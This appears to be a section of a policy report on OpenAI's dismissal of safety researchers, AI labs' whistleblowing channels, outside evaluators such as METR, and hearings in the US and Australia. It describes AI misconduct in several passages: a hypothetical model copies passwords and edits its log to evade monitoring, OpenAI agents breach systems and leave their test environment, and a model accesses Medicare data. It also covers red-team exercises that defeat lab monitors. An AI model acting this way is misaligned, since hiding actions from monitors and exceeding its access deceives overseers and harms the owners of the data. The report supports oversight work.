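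The details of OpenAI's explanation have changed more than its substance. From the first day, it said that the three had mishandled sensitive information in ways that went beyond sharing it with an outside organisation. It later told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once. The clearest inconsistency is in Wang's case. OpenAI's first statement mentioned "accessing" sensitive information, but a spokeswoman later said that access was not the problem.

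The researchers have also added to their account. On 8 October Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR and had given "no other reasons". He and Balesni later told the Journal that the company had cited their disappearing messages. Both statements can be true if the messages were part of how Korbak communicated with METR's contractor, but his first post did not mention that Signal was involved.

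### How well OpenAI's account holds up

OpenAI's version is plausible. A technology publication had reported on the design of OpenAI's most valuable model, investigators suspected someone who was in contact with at least two OpenAI employees, and those employees had used an unapproved app that deletes messages. An employer could reasonably find this alarming. Other companies guard the same kind of information. Anthropic, for example, excludes model architectures from what its employees should share with METR.

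But these facts justify an investigation more clearly than they justify dismissal. Someone can be in contact with a suspected leaker without leaking anything, and the use of disappearing messages does not prove what the messages said. In its statement, OpenAI accused the three of a "significant breach of trust" other than being The Information's source. Nobody outside the company can evaluate that accusation.

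Wang says she opened one email by accident and reported herself. If her account is complete, OpenAI did not keep its promise to forgive mistakes made in good faith. Otherwise, both she and the company have left out something important. In that same statement, OpenAI also denied ever having dismissed anyone for raising concerns, a claim that at least one former employee disputes.

No independent body has publicly reviewed OpenAI's investigation. METR could probably say whether Korbak's communication with it was unusual, but it declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, which could ask to see the evidence without publishing confidential details. The committee has not announced a review.

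Based on the public evidence, OpenAI probably found that at least some of the researchers had used a channel it had not approved. It has not shown that they disclosed anything secret, or that it would have dismissed less critical employees for the same conduct. The researchers have not shown that their criticism was the real reason for their dismissal.

### Two earlier disputed dismissals

OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher on its Superalignment team, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov in 2024 after an internal investigation into an alleged leak, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

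Aschenbrenner later gave a detailed account of his dismissal, which thezvi's *OpenAI #8* discussed at the time. He said he had written a memo in 2023 warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with board members, and OpenAI's human resources department then gave him a formal warning. He said that when the company dismissed him the following spring, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

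The alleged leak was a document about future safety measures that Aschenbrenner had sent to three outside researchers for feedback. He said this was normal practice at OpenAI and that he had removed sensitive material first. When he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI (AI roughly as capable as people) by 2027 or 2028. He considered that timeline already public. OpenAI told The New York Times that it appreciated his concerns about security but that they had not led to his departure.

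Aschenbrenner's case closely resembles Balesni's. Both men sent safety documents to outside researchers, said they had removed the secrets, and lost their jobs after a leak investigation. The biggest difference is that Aschenbrenner could identify the document and the sentence that OpenAI objected to, so outsiders could judge whether the objection was reasonable. Mowshowitz thinks Aschenbrenner's dismissal may have influenced how OpenAI handled the later ones, because giving explicit reasons in 2024 made the company look worse. This is speculation, but it would explain why OpenAI said so little in 2026.

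The other case is less similar to the researchers' dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had opposed the planned launch of "adult mode", a feature that would let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. She worried that it could harm users and doubted that the company could keep the material away from teenagers.

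OpenAI told Beiermeister that it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work. The evidence needed to decide who was right, about how she treated the colleague, is not public. The allegation has no direct connection with her objection to the product, whereas OpenAI's complaints about Korbak and Balesni concerned outside contacts that the two researchers considered part of their safety work.

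These cases give outsiders some reason to be sceptical when OpenAI denies that criticism played a part in a dismissal. But they attracted attention because the employees were critics, so they do not establish a pattern. A fair comparison would include critics who kept their jobs and people whom OpenAI dismissed for similar conduct with no dispute over safety. The company has not published figures on either group.

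### The House letter and the word "whistleblower"

The three researchers are known to have raised concerns with colleagues, executives, a board member and outside researchers. None is known to have taken a safety concern to a regulator, a member of Congress or another government body before OpenAI dismissed them. Wang signed the petition addressed to the US government, but it was a public appeal for a policy, not a report about OpenAI's conduct.

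Representative Greg Casar and other lawmakers called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" in their letter of 29 October. The researchers fit the everyday meaning of the word because they had warned people about a danger at their employer, but whether the law protected their warnings depends on the statute and on whom they told.

The lawmakers wrote that OpenAI had dismissed the researchers "for sharing information with an outside AI safety group". This goes beyond what either side has established, because OpenAI says the misconduct was wider and the researchers deny sharing anything confidential. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, including people who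 had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

OpenAI maintains that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, so it could easily answer "no" to the question about other dismissals. It would be more useful to ask how many employees its investigators had found communicating with outsiders through unapproved channels, and what happened to each of them. OpenAI could answer that without naming anyone.

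The promise the lawmakers want would also need limits. If it covered any "safety information", an employee could send a model's full design to an outsider and claim protection by arguing that the design made the model harder to monitor. OpenAI could instead promise to protect disclosures to approved evaluators and government agencies, and tell staff in advance what they may share with each.

### Evidence of a chilling effect

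A chilling effect occurs when people stop saying things they are entitled to say because they fear punishment. Even a justified dismissal can have this effect if colleagues do not know what the dismissed person did wrong. An OpenAI employee who believes the company's statement still cannot tell from it whether sending METR a Signal message would get her fired.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that people inside the company were spreading "vague rumors" to discredit the three. Both accounts are second-hand and come from people in a dispute with OpenAI, although frightened employees would be unlikely to come forward. Mowshowitz noted that current OpenAI staff had not commented on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, or they may have had no information or thought it improper to discuss their colleagues.

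Former employees saw a risk to outside oversight. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, argued that embedded evaluators can do their job only if safety researchers have clear lines of trust with both the evaluators and the executives. An evaluator who is new to a company often needs someone to point out which logs or test results matter. If employees answer only the questions they are asked, the evaluator may receive every document they request and still miss the problem.

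There is some evidence against a broad chilling effect. The researchers had feared that OpenAI might withdraw from outside evaluation, but it did not. In October it announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* also reported that the company had committed to finalising contracts with outside assessors. Official cooperation therefore continued, but employees may not have felt free to speak candidly during it.

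Complaints about a chilling effect at OpenAI also predate these dismissals. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that a chilling effect discouraged people from publishing research on the risks of AGI. His earlier complaint makes any new silence harder to attribute to the dismissals alone, though Korbak's public criticism two years later suggests that the effect did not silence everyone.

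Comparing behaviour before and after October 2026 would provide better evidence. Researchers could count how often OpenAI's safety staff publish with outside co-authors or criticise the company under their own names. METR could say whether employees now contact it less often. No one has published such a comparison.

### Developments since the dismissals

None of the three researchers is known to have sued OpenAI or filed a complaint with a government agency over the dismissals, though an agency might keep a complaint confidential. No congressional committee is known to have held a hearing on the dismissals. OpenAI has not publicly answered the House letter or published the rules the researchers requested on working with outside organisations.

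California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the company's testing and security, and the researchers are not parties to it. In the complaint, the state Attorney General's Office blames the breach on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Korbak and Balesni worked on the breach investigation, so either side could seek their testimony. If they testified against OpenAI, its lawyers might use the dismissals to attack their credibility, which could make the researchers' evidence about why they lost their jobs relevant in court.

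## The companies' own reporting channels and outside evaluators

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed asked the company for clear rules on what safety staff may tell outside organisations. OpenAI already had a written policy on raising concerns, but it mainly covers reports inside the company and to government. Its rivals have their own policies, some of them unpublished. Several developers have also given outside evaluators access, which provides another authorised way to share findings outside the company.

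### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Anthropic published a narrower one in December 2025. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, published survey answers from five companies, which did not include Meta. xAI said in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that it had a policy but kept it private. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) linked to the general code of conduct for Google, which owns Google DeepMind.

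Google's parent company and Meta are listed on Nasdaq, which requires a public code of conduct that protects people who report suspected breaches. Federal law also requires listed companies to let employees report accounting problems anonymously to the board's audit committee, though neither rule was written to deal with dangerous AI models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
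|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document and date | *Raising Concerns Policy*, January 2026 | Policy on breaches of its safety commitments, December 2025 | Google's code of conduct, November 2025 | Survey answer, November 2025 | General code of conduct; no survey answer, November 2025 |
| Public? | Yes | Yes, but policies on other misconduct were private | Yes, the general code | No | Yes, the general code |
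| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and others working for OpenAI | Employees and directors; apparently also research partners and evaluators | Employees | Not public | Employees |
| About what | Misconduct and any good-faith AI safety concern | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Breaches of law, the code or other Google policies | Not public | Breaches of the code |
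| To whom | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or an anonymous line; safety concerns go to Compliance if normal discussion fails | Responsible Scaling Officer | Manager, HR, compliance staff or a helpline | Not public | Not established |
| Anonymously? | Yes | Yes | Yes for accounting; otherwise not established | Not public | Yes for accounting; otherwise not established |
| Who investigates | Internal investigators for misconduct; Compliance and experts review safety concerns | Responsible Scaling Officer | Not established | Not public | Not established |
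| Does the board see it? | Sometimes, if staff escalate it | Substantial cases, and reports about the officer | Accounting complaints | Not public | Accounting complaints |
| Retaliation | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not public | Forbidden |
| Contact with government expressly allowed? | Yes, without telling OpenAI | Not established | Yes, for suspected lawbreaking | Not public | Not established |

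OpenAI accepts the widest range of reports, but it handles complaints about people more formally than complaints about models. Under its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, check the investigators for conflicts of interest, and update the reporter within 30 days. These steps do not apply to an "AI Safety Concern", such as unsafe model behaviour or weak safeguards. For those reports, the Compliance team checks whether "the right decision makers" are deciding with enough information. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it.

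This makes some sense, because a compliance officer can establish whether someone forged a document but probably not whether a model is dangerous. But a well-informed executive can still make a reckless decision, and the review may then end with the finding that the proper person made it.

The line between the two categories is also awkward because it depends on intent, which is often the hardest thing for an employee to know. Non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework is a safety concern, while an intentional violation of an AI safety policy is misconduct. An employee who discovers that her team skipped a required test therefore gets a formal investigation if she can credibly allege that someone skipped it on purpose.

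OpenAI's policy defines retaliation broadly enough to include isolating someone or reducing their responsibilities. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and an employer and a dismissed critic are most likely to disagree about that exclusion. The policy also lists using "non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct. This supports OpenAI's position that its staff had notice of such a rule before it dismissed the three researchers, although the company has not said which policies it relied on.

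The policy clearly allows staff to go to a government agency or to Congress without notifying OpenAI, and the company points them to the California attorney general's hotline. The whistleblowers who complained to the SEC in 2024 had alleged that staff needed OpenAI's consent to do so. The policy defines "outside authorities" as government bodies, so an employee who contacts METR or a newspaper cannot rely on the same promise.

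Anthropic's policy covers much less. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI workers, pointed out that the policy applies only to suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic's models need as they become more capable. Anthropic said other policies, which it had not published, covered other misconduct. If Anthropic weakens a commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can no longer use this channel to report breaches of the original commitment.

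Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes two staff channels for safety matters besides the one for reporting breaches: an emergency system for harmful uses of the company's services and a forum for suggesting improvements. It describes only the breach channel as anonymous. Reports through that channel go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that co-founder Jared Kaplan took over in October 2024. He has the authority to act on a report, but he is also a senior executive with a stake in the company's success. To address that problem, Anthropic promised that reports about the officer's own conduct could go to members of the board.

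### One finding, two companies

Suppose a researcher is testing a new model on a routine programming task. The model copies a file of passwords, then edits its activity log so that the monitoring program detects nothing unusual. The researcher notices only because the computer kept a separate record. Her manager thinks the test was faulty and wants to release the model in three weeks.

At OpenAI, a tester's manager and team see her finding on the first day, and the manager could order a second test that afternoon. If he refuses, she can report to Compliance under her own name or anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI opened in April 2024, according to its web page *Raising Concerns Policy*. OpenAI promises that it cannot trace a report through the line's technical data. But Compliance will consult experts on the subject, and if only four people worked on the test, an expert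 may guess who reported it.

Compliance may then close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee could halt the release over executives' objections, but it may never hear of the finding. The review has no deadline, so the model may be on sale before it is finished. Compliance will tell the researcher when the review ends, but it warns in the policy that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's satisfaction. Nobody outside OpenAI learns of the finding unless the company announces it or she contacts a government body.

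At Anthropic, her manager has the same chance to act on the first day, and she can also post the result to the internal forum. It is less clear whether she can use the anonymous channel, because a model that hides an action has not necessarily put Anthropic in breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy. She would have a better case if Anthropic had relied on that monitor to meet one of its commitments.

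If her report qualifies, the Responsible Scaling Officer sees it. In the 2025 version of the policy, he and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were adequate, so he could act quickly on a report. Anthropic is not known to have published a deadline for him. The board would hear of the case if he considered it substantial enough to include in one of his regular updates.

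The larger difference is that people from METR now work in Anthropic's offices. The researcher could show them the altered log, and Anthropic encourages her to talk to them as she would to a colleague who works on alignment. The METR staff cannot stop the release, but they can publish what she found without asking permission.

So staff at OpenAI have a clearer way to get the finding to a board committee, while staff at Anthropic have a clearer way to get it to outsiders. OpenAI has promised to bring in evaluators too, which could remove much of the difference in access to outsiders. OpenAI staff may still hesitate to talk to them, since Korbak says the company dismissed him for how he communicated with METR.

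### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in a September 2026 essay that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their laboratories. Anthropic committed to doing this, and OpenAI promised to follow.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees have company laptops, office space and internal tools. They may publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can have only limited categories of material removed, including customer data, attorney-client privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

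METR may also tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article. This discourages Anthropic from interpreting the categories too broadly, because METR could object publicly.

The exception for architecture protects secrets that a rival could copy, but it also affects what METR can say about monitorability. If Anthropic adopted a design that made a model's reasoning harder to read, METR could presumably report that monitoring had become less reliable, but it might not be able to say that the design was the cause. Other researchers would need to know the cause to judge whether the problem would get worse.

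Legal privilege could matter too, as it did at Meta. If Anthropic's lawyers advised on an incident, METR might have to leave out their advice.

Most evaluators get less access than METR. UA.News describes three tiers of access. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and may publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier.

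Anthropic compared METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Banks get teams of rotating inspectors, he said, whereas six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about a full audit, but six people could still follow up a specific warning, particularly if an employee told them where to look.

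### OpenAI's narrower terms

The terms were much tighter when OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face breach. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the date range they could investigate, and the agreement limited them to seven questions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the records.

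OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report. The investigators describe several of the cuts:

- Their private report quoted more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased others.
- OpenAI removed some figures about the amount of data, to protect its intellectual property.
- It removed part of the name that one of the agents had given itself, for the same reason.

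METR states that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but the statement is useful because METR would have to change or withhold it if OpenAI redacted something important.

The limits on what the investigation could cover weakened it more than the redactions did. In his summary for Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards among the questions that the agreement excluded. The investigators could therefore explain in detail what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had monitored the agents properly, which was what worried the two employees in their emails.

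Readers on the forum LessWrong made further criticisms in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. One argued against calling the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and refuse to invite METR next time. Another complained that the investigators had no access to the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had also withdrawn that model from its own researchers. A third reader noted in OpenAI's favour that it had twice invited the investigators back after the original two days proved too short.

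Wijk and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions. The admission is a good reason to trust their candour, but also to want evaluators whose access does not depend on the company's goodwill.

Earlier in the year, METR had negotiated something in between. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. xAI did not take part. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they "had no editorial control", according to METR's thread as reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk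 Report*.

The public cannot always check the evidence behind a report, even when nothing is redacted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on, but Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests that nobody outside the company could see. METR had received answers to more than two dozen questions, and tried to mark where private evidence had influenced its conclusions.

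OpenAI's autumn pilot had an even narrower subject, but it covered a question that the August investigation had left out. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR published the results on 22 October. It had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March and also found new weaknesses there. Such exercises are good at finding flaws in one system, but the testers are no longer there when the next worrying result appears.

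### Whether evaluators tell the government

Bank inspectors work for a regulator, so the government learns what they find. METR is a private nonprofit, and CNA mentions no duty to pass findings to a government in its account of the October terms. American law does not appear to impose a general duty to do so. Laws that require reports of AI incidents usually place that duty on the developer.

METR may inform officials through its published reports, and it can also communicate with them directly. Its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on AI agent incidents on 30 September. Whether METR could privately give a regulator information that Anthropic had redacted would depend on METR's contract with Anthropic, which is not public. A subpoena would help only if the regulator knew what information to request.

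Financial auditors work under stricter reporting rules. An auditor who finds signs of lawbreaking at a listed American company must make sure the audit committee knows. If the violation is serious and the board does not fix it, the auditor may have to resign or issue a critical report, and the SEC must be told within days. A similar rule for AI evaluators would make it harder for a company to ignore a finding. It might also make companies less willing to let evaluators in, unless the law also required them to give access.

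AIWI reads Anthropic's reporting policy as probably open to evaluation organisations. If so, a METR employee could formally report a finding to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the finding would go back to Anthropic itself.

### Whether employees know and trust the channels

A reporting policy does little if employees have never heard of it or expect that using it will end their careers. AIWI, which is campaigning for companies to publish their policies, claims to have evidence that many AI employees "don't know, understand, or trust" them. A post for the campaign, *Call on AI companies*, draws on interviews with insiders, which can show why people distrust a channel but not how many do.

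AIWI has since begun a survey with Coventry University that could answer the second question. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what concerns they might raise, what stops them and which channels they know. The survey was still running in June 2026. No sample size or results are public, and there are no published numbers from any other known survey of lab employees on this subject.

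Even when the survey is complete, its respondents may not be representative, because employees with a grievance may be more likely to respond and the most frightened may not dare to. Respondents do not have to name their employer, and AIWI has said it will not rank companies, so the results may not show whether OpenAI's staff trust their company's reporting channel more than Anthropic's staff trust theirs.

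The companies could publish better evidence. They know how many safety reports they received, how long each took to handle, how many reached the board and how many led to a change. None of the five is known to release these figures for AI safety concerns.

### The argument over reporting internally first

Going to the company first makes the most sense when a danger is urgent, because its staff can stop a test at once. By contrast, METR estimates that a full independent investigation of an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete records and interview staff.

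Colleagues also know the background, which is OpenAI's stated reason for preferring that staff discuss safety concerns during their normal work. A result that looks alarming may have come from a broken test, and a colleague may be able to say so. An official who received the same result would probably have to ask the company to explain it.

Each additional organisation that holds a dangerous finding also gives attackers another place they could steal it from. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information, but its employee-level access to Anthropic makes it a more attractive target.

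Most whistleblowers seem to accept these arguments, or at least begin by acting on them. *Call on AI companies* cites SEC data showing that about three-quarters of the agency's whistleblower award recipients had first tried to deal with the problem inside their organisation.

One objection to relying on internal channels is that employees may be unable to enforce the policies behind them. A company writes its own policy, decides whether it has complied and can usually change the text when it likes. AIWI argues that such policies create no legally enforceable rights unless they say so explicitly, and that at-will employment weakens them further. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised an earlier version of OpenAI's policy for lacking specific guarantees. The January 2026 version sets out detailed procedures, but an employee who sued OpenAI for breaking it would probably still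 need a statute to win.

AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and concludes that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure does not establish this, because if most people report internally, most retaliation cases will involve internal reporters even if both routes are equally risky. A fair comparison would need the rate of retaliation against each group. AIWI may still be right, because an employer that never learns of an anonymous report to an agency cannot easily punish the person who made it.

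AIWI has also compared six cases of named whistleblowers. All six tried internal channels first and went outside later, and in each case the company changed something. Shane Jones raised concerns that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures. Microsoft kept the product on the market but updated some of its safety features. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, left Google in a dispute over a paper. She said Google had fired her, but Google said she had resigned. These cases show that internal channels can fail and that outside pressure can help. They cannot show how often either happens, because concerns that managers resolve quickly rarely become public.

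The emails OpenAI employees sent before the Hugging Face breach are a better test of the argument that internal channels are faster. The employees wrote directly to people with the power to act, but those people put the release schedule first. Internal reporting leads to quick action only when the person who receives the report is willing to delay a release.

It makes sense to encourage employees to report internally first, but not to make whistleblower protection depend on it. Starting internally does little harm when a researcher trusts her manager, but if the manager has already chosen a release date, it may use up the only weeks in which a regulator could have asked useful questions. California has required large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel since January 2026, and it lets covered employees report to the state without using that channel first.

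## Testimony under oath by companies and former staff

A witness at a hearing has to answer or decline in public, whereas a company replying to a letter has weeks to word its answer and can leave out any question it dislikes. A false answer under oath can also be a crime. Companies still control much of what officials learn, because they usually choose who testifies for them. Former employees speak for themselves, but most have signed confidentiality agreements.

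### The Senate hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal heard testimony from four people who had worked inside AI companies, but not from the companies themselves.

Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within days. She told the senators that the leading companies were seriously trying to build AGI, and that people outside the industry tended to underestimate this. She also said her time on the board had taught her that a company's internal safeguards are fragile when a lot of money is at stake.

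William Saunders, the former OpenAI researcher who had signed the Right to Warn letter, made more specific claims:

- For long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.
- OpenAI had repeatedly put releasing products ahead of rigorous testing, and might miss dangerous abilities in future models.
- Its new model, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.
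- AGI might be only three years away, and nobody knew how to make sure it would be safe.

OpenAI had published the finding about o1 a few days earlier, and the date for AGI was a forecast. The claim about security was the most valuable to the senators because only an insider could have made it. Saunders gave no documents to prove it, but as an engineer he was well placed to know what he could have copied. Leopold Aschenbrenner had also warned OpenAI's board about weak security in 2023. Saunders did not explain how to exploit the weaknesses. OpenAI is not known to have taken action against him over his testimony.

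The other two witnesses were Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, and David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta. Mitchell said that developers had too little incentive to study how people might use or misuse their systems. Harris argued against relying on voluntary promises.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Two years later, Jacob Coxon became the best-known critic to leave a frontier developer. He was 27 and worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, not on safety. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving both the company and the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work could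 not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to build such powerful systems.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and his equity would have vested after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He still held equity in OpenAI, which he also criticised. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that his forecasts are right.

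He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals. He worried that it would later do so, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". The press called him a whistleblower, but he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a law or its own rules, so an investigator would have had no particular incident to look into.

Anthropic did not immediately reply to requests for comment, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). A spokesperson later said that the company had "always been transparent that AI will bring both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*. The statement did not address Coxon's claim that the company was acting irresponsibly.

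Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. (KSL reported his estimate as under 10%, but the post that Stanciuc quotes puts it above 10%.) He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He later added that Anthropic had acknowledged the concern in its risk report but considered present models unlikely to gain that kind of power.

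Hubinger and Coxon therefore agreed about the size of the danger but not about whether to keep working at Anthropic. Staff who stay can improve the company's safety work and see its results, while those who leave can campaign for regulation without having to consider a manager, but gradually lose touch with what the newest models can do.

### New York City questions four companies

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned current and former employees of AI companies. All 51 members could take part because the council sat as a Committee of the Whole. Its speaker, Julie Menin, said the city had to act because the federal government was letting the companies regulate themselves, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*.

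Meta confirmed in late September that it would take part, but by Menin's account Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them, as Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports. The council subpoenaed SpaceX, whose AI business, SpaceXAI, was formerly xAI. SpaceX replied by letter that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend. CBS News reported that the city was taking legal action.

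Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The other three companies sent policy staff: Morgan Dwyer for OpenAI, Alice Friend for Google and Shane Cahill for Meta (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). A policy employee can explain what a company promises but may not know what happened during a particular test, and can truthfully say so under oath without risk.

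In an American civil lawsuit, a company that receives a proper demand must choose and prepare a representative to testify about what the company knows. Hearings usually have no such rule. The council could have limited the problem by sending its questions in advance or by naming the people it wanted, such as whoever was on call when OpenAI's agents left their test environment.

Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk of a catastrophe. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that Dwyer said she did not know, and did not think it mattered whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Dwyer added that companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that people would keep control of them. Menin called the answer "flippant at best" and concluded that none of the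 four companies could give a figure.

Dwyer had a reasonable defence, because there is no accepted method for calculating this risk, and a number given under oath might have sounded more scientific than it was. But Hubinger had given an estimate and labelled it as personal. Anthropic's witness, who worked at the same company as Hubinger, did not offer a figure, according to Menin's summary. A company's representative has more reason to be careful than an employee posting under his own name, because a plaintiff or a regulator could quote the testimony against the company.

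Menin was also dissatisfied with the answers about who is liable when a model causes serious financial harm or death. Friend said that "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI". That leaves unclear whether a victim should sue the developer, the business that used the model or the person who gave it instructions.

The former employees readily answered the question about catastrophe. Coxon told the council that, on the current path, it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", possibly ending in extinction. When asked about competition with China, Alex Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind, said there was a reasonably high chance that "we are racing to build and grow our own adversary here at home". Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, asked the industry to be more transparent and to slow the development of the leading models.

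The witnesses could give these opinions without revealing anything confidential. The accounts of the hearing contain no report that any of the three described an unpublished test or a warning that managers had ignored. The companies' witnesses could have obtained permission to discuss internal facts, but mostly offered general assurances. Both groups would have been more useful on questions with a factual answer, such as "How many times in the past year did your agents reach the internet without permission?" California's investigators later obtained a count of similar incidents from OpenAI.

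Because of Dwyer's statement about when to train a model, officials can now ask OpenAI to produce the "extremely strong case" for each new model and say who reviewed it. The statement was a view about what companies should do, so OpenAI would not have lied if it later trained a model without such a case.

### OpenAI's apology in Sydney

A day later, a parliamentary inquiry on AI met in the New South Wales Parliament building in Sydney and questioned OpenAI about something that had already happened. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, these were the main dates:

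- **18 June 2026:** an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system.
- **August:** OpenAI learned of the access while it was reviewing its training records after the Hugging Face breach.
- **10 September:** OpenAI told the Australian government, by emailing a publicly listed address.
- **Late September:** the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had breached several government websites.
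- **6 October:** Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at the hearing.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". This suggests OpenAI had waited until it understood more. The delay after it discovered the access was at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks. A company might need a few days to confirm that its records are accurate, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning while it checked. An email to a public address was also a poor way to reach the officials responsible for Medicare's security.

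Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) also reported that the company admitted its first responses "fell short". Kwon described the breach as accidental and not very sophisticated. OpenAI says the model was looking for answers during an evaluation and reached no personal health records. Australia's government has set up a taskforce that could test those claims.

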